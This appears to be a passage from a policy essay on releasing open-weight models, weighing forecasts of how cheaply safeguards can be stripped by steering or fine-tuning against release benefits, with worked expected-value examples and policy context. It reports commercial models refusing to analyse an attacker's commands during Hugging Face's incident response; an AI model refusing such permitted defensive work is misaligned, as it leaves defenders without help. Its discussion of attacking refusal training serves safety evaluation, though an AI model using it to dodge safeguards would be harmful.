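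Z.AI said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, and the model card contains no results from tampering tests. The licence allows fine-tuning. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above ten billion dollars that want to offer the model as a service, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports. The two weeks gave Z.AI time to find problems, but the safeguards could become harder to remove only if Z.AI changed the weights.

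### What governments ask about tampering

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that, for open models that pose systemic risk, the code calls for model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and protection against cyberattacks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because developers can't easily monitor open weights afterwards. These provisions are broad enough to include tampering tests, which a forecast could help developers plan.

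The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on misuse. Commey (2026) writes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the second draft covers a model's whole life cycle and calls for attention to marginal risk and separate evaluations in each domain.

The federal government otherwise asks little of open-weight developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window for the government to review frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, the administration told leading companies that it would not test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

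That exemption may not last, as Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government might review open-weight models later if their capabilities jump. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published the details, so it was unclear which models the scheme covers. For now, federal policy largely leaves US developers to decide how much tampering to test.

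### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of good. If harmful behaviour turns out to be cheap to elicit, the release would also do 5 units of harm. Withholding the model counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that elicitation is cheap, the expected value of release is

$$1 - 5p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 20 per cent. These numbers, and those that follow, are illustrative.

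Now suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are cheap to attack, and that a forecast is right 75 per cent of the time, both for those models and for the rest. The forecast would be wrongly reassuring for about 75 of the 300 and correctly reassuring for about 525 of the other 700. So of the 600 models with a reassuring forecast, 75 would be cheap to attack, or 12.5 per cent. A developer that initially put the chance of its model being cheap to attack at 30 per cent would have withheld the model, but should release it after a reassuring forecast.

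If 900 of the 1,000 models are cheap to attack, the forecast wrongly classes 225 of them as not cheap to attack, and correctly classes 75 of the other 100 that way. A model with a favourable forecast therefore has a 75 per cent chance of being cheap to attack, down from 90 per cent before the forecast, and the developer should still withhold it.

| Probability of cheap elicitation before the forecast | After a reassuring forecast | After an alarming forecast | Best decision |
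|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 13.6% | Release in either case |
| 30% | 12.5% | 56.3% | Release only if the forecast is reassuring |
| 90% | 75.0% | 96.4% | Withhold in either case |

With these costs and this accuracy, the forecast can change the decision only if the developer starts with a probability between about 8 and 43 per cent. For ordinary refusal training, the starting probability should be far higher, because Hossain and colleagues, among others, removed it easily. If the developer starts at 90 per cent, a forecast would have to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to change the decision. A starting probability of 30 per cent is more plausible for a model that never learned the dangerous material, or for a new defence that has survived the standard attacks.

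Starting from 30 per cent, the forecast has to be right a little over 63 per cent of the time. Granularity, the best-studied predictor of search length, correctly orders about 63 per cent of random pairs of traits. Ordering pairs is a different task from classifying models as easy or hard to attack, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that current predictors would be borderline even in a favourable case.

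Counting only marginal risk raises the threshold. If half of the harm would happen anyway through other models, the release adds only 2.5 units of harm and is worthwhile at any probability below 40 per cent. The developer that started at 30 per cent would then release the model without a forecast, and only a forecast that raised its estimate above 40 per cent would stop it.

The example also treats cheap elicitation as a single event, but a steering forecast covers only one route to harmful behaviour. Suppose a reassuring forecast lowers the probability of cheap steering to 12.5 per cent, and fine-tuning has an independent 30 per cent chance of being cheap. The chance that at least one route is cheap is then 1 − 0.875 × 0.7, or about 39 per cent, so the developer should still withhold the model.

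### The cost of false reassurance

In this example, releasing a model that is easy to attack loses 4 units, the harm minus the benefit, while withholding a safe one loses 1. The developer can also correct a false alarm by releasing the model later, but it can't recall the weights after a false reassurance.

A developer should therefore be willing to accept a forecast that is wrong more often, if fewer of its mistakes are false reassurance. Suppose that it sets a stricter standard for calling a forecast reassuring. The forecast now wrongly reassures it about only 10 per cent of models that are cheap to attack, but raises a false alarm about 45 per cent of the others. For 1,000 models with a starting probability of 30 per cent, the results are:

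| | Original standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that are right | 75% | 65.5% |
| Models released | 600 | 415 |
| Released models that are cheap to attack | 75 | 30 |
| Benefit minus harm | 225 | 265 |

The stricter standard makes the forecast less accurate but leads to better release decisions. Predictors are usually scored by correlation or overall accuracy, which count both kinds of mistake equally and would make the wrong standard look better here. Evaluators should instead measure how often a predictor calls a behaviour hard to elicit when a search soon elicits it. Studies of steering predictors rarely report this rate.

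### Choosing tests, setting budgets and replacing tests

A forecast needs the least accuracy when evaluators use it only to choose which behaviours to test in full. If 8 of 40 behaviours are easy to elicit and the evaluator can test only ten, choosing at random finds two of the eight on average. If a predictor ranks an easy behaviour above a hard one 63 per cent of the time, testing the ten it ranks as easiest finds about three, assuming its scores follow a normal distribution. The gain is modest, but ranking errors only make testing less efficient, provided that nobody treats an untested behaviour as safe. Testing a few low-ranked behaviours would show whether the ranking works.

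Such rankings would be more useful when there are many models to evaluate. Casper and colleagues describe the difficulty of evaluating thousands of models, including those on sites such as Hugging Face, when tampering attacks take so much computing. Developers face this problem on a smaller scale, since Concordia AI and Z.AI advise them to re-test whatever is affected by a material change in training, architecture or tools. A measurement that takes minutes could help them decide which tests to repeat first.

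Setting a test budget requires an estimate of the number of trials, which is harder to produce than a ranking. Suppose a forecaster expects a search to take 20 trials on average, and each trial has the same independent chance of success. A budget of 60 trials then has a 95 per cent chance of finding a working setting. If the true average is 60, three times the forecast, the same budget has only a 64 per cent chance, and an evaluator who finds nothing may wrongly conclude that the behaviour is hard to elicit. It would be safer to fix a minimum budget for every behaviour and use forecasts only to extend it, so that a bad forecast could waste computing but not cut a test short.

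A forecast needs to be most accurate when it replaces a test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses when regulators should accept a less burdensome evaluation. Researchers would first have to determine the minimum information an evaluation must provide, and then show that the less burdensome one is equally effective. No steering predictor comes close to that standard. Bhattarai and Alhanai obtained some of the highest correlations, but they used only one way of building steering vectors, tested only multiple-choice questions, and did not check whether steering made free text less fluent.

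Replacing a steering test would also save little, even for a very large model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so it needs at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a 50-trial search took 3.75 hours on 24 of these processors, the same time as for Gemma 3 27B on one, it would cost about $250 at the rental price used earlier. A developer about to release such a model can easily afford that. Replacing tests that need months of expert work would save much more, but nobody has shown that activation measurements can predict their results.

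### Whom withholding delays

The worked example values withholding a model at zero, but withholding can also do harm. Commey models this by comparing how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes for a model they can't download. A state agency or organised criminal group might steal weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have to wait for a substitute.

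If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Release therefore adds expected capability of

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $q$ is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so release would add more to the defenders' capability if the model were equally useful to both. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5 instead, it would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability. Casual attackers have few substitutes at any time and gain nearly the full capability from a release.

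Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, and giving selected defenders access before a public release was best in 31.3 per cent. Keeping access under the developer's control was best in 18.3 per cent, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for developer-controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions.

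Elicitation effort has a limited role in Commey's model. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, so a forecast of how long that takes them would change nothing. Safeguards are still worth having if they deter enough casual misuse without obstructing too much legitimate work. A forecast could help estimate that deterrence, mainly for the period before somebody publishes an altered copy.

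Under the model, GLM-5.3's two-week delay also seems too short to give defenders much of a head start. Early access helps only if defenders deploy protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, selected defenders take almost five months on average to deploy protection. The chance that they do so in time is about 9 per cent with a two-week delay and about 72 per cent with the 1.72-year delay that comes out best in Commey's baseline calculation. The rates are assumptions, and Z.AI also wanted the two weeks for its own safety tests.

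The benefits of release are as uncertain as the risks. Those listed by Concordia AI and Z.AI include outside scrutiny, safety research, local use of sensitive data and less concentration of power. The Business Software Alliance also emphasises lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). More specifically, when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

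A developer might therefore learn more from a better estimate of these benefits than from a better forecast of elicitation. In the worked example, doubling the benefit raises the acceptable probability of cheap elicitation from 20 to 40 per cent. In Commey's calculations, the share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 31.5 per cent in the quarter of cases with the smallest benefits from release to 6.5 per cent in the quarter with the largest. When attackers found substitutes faster, this share fell less, from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent.

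### Whether to publish the predictors

Attackers can also use a tool that shows evaluators which behaviours are easy to elicit, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge. The risk depends on what the tool predicts. A ranking of layers directly shortens an attacker's search, while an estimate of search length only helps the attacker choose which behaviour to try.

Even a ranking of layers gives an attacker little help with the simple searches that researchers have studied. The ranking that Robertson and colleagues tested saved about a dollar of computing per search. A ranking could help much more with attacks that steer several layers at once.

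Keeping the predictor secret would also make its forecasts less trustworthy. If a developer used a private predictor to justify a release, outsiders couldn't check whether the predictor had worked on other models or whether the developer had trained the released model to score well on it. A skilled attacker could probably build a similar predictor anyway, because anyone can measure the activations of a published model.

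It therefore seems sensible to publish the methods and their error rates on harmless traits, but to be more careful with results for particular harmful behaviours, which evaluators could share privately with developers and each other. The most sensitive results concern models whose weights are already public, because a forecast that a harmful behaviour is easy to elicit would point attackers to a weakness that the developer can no longer fix.
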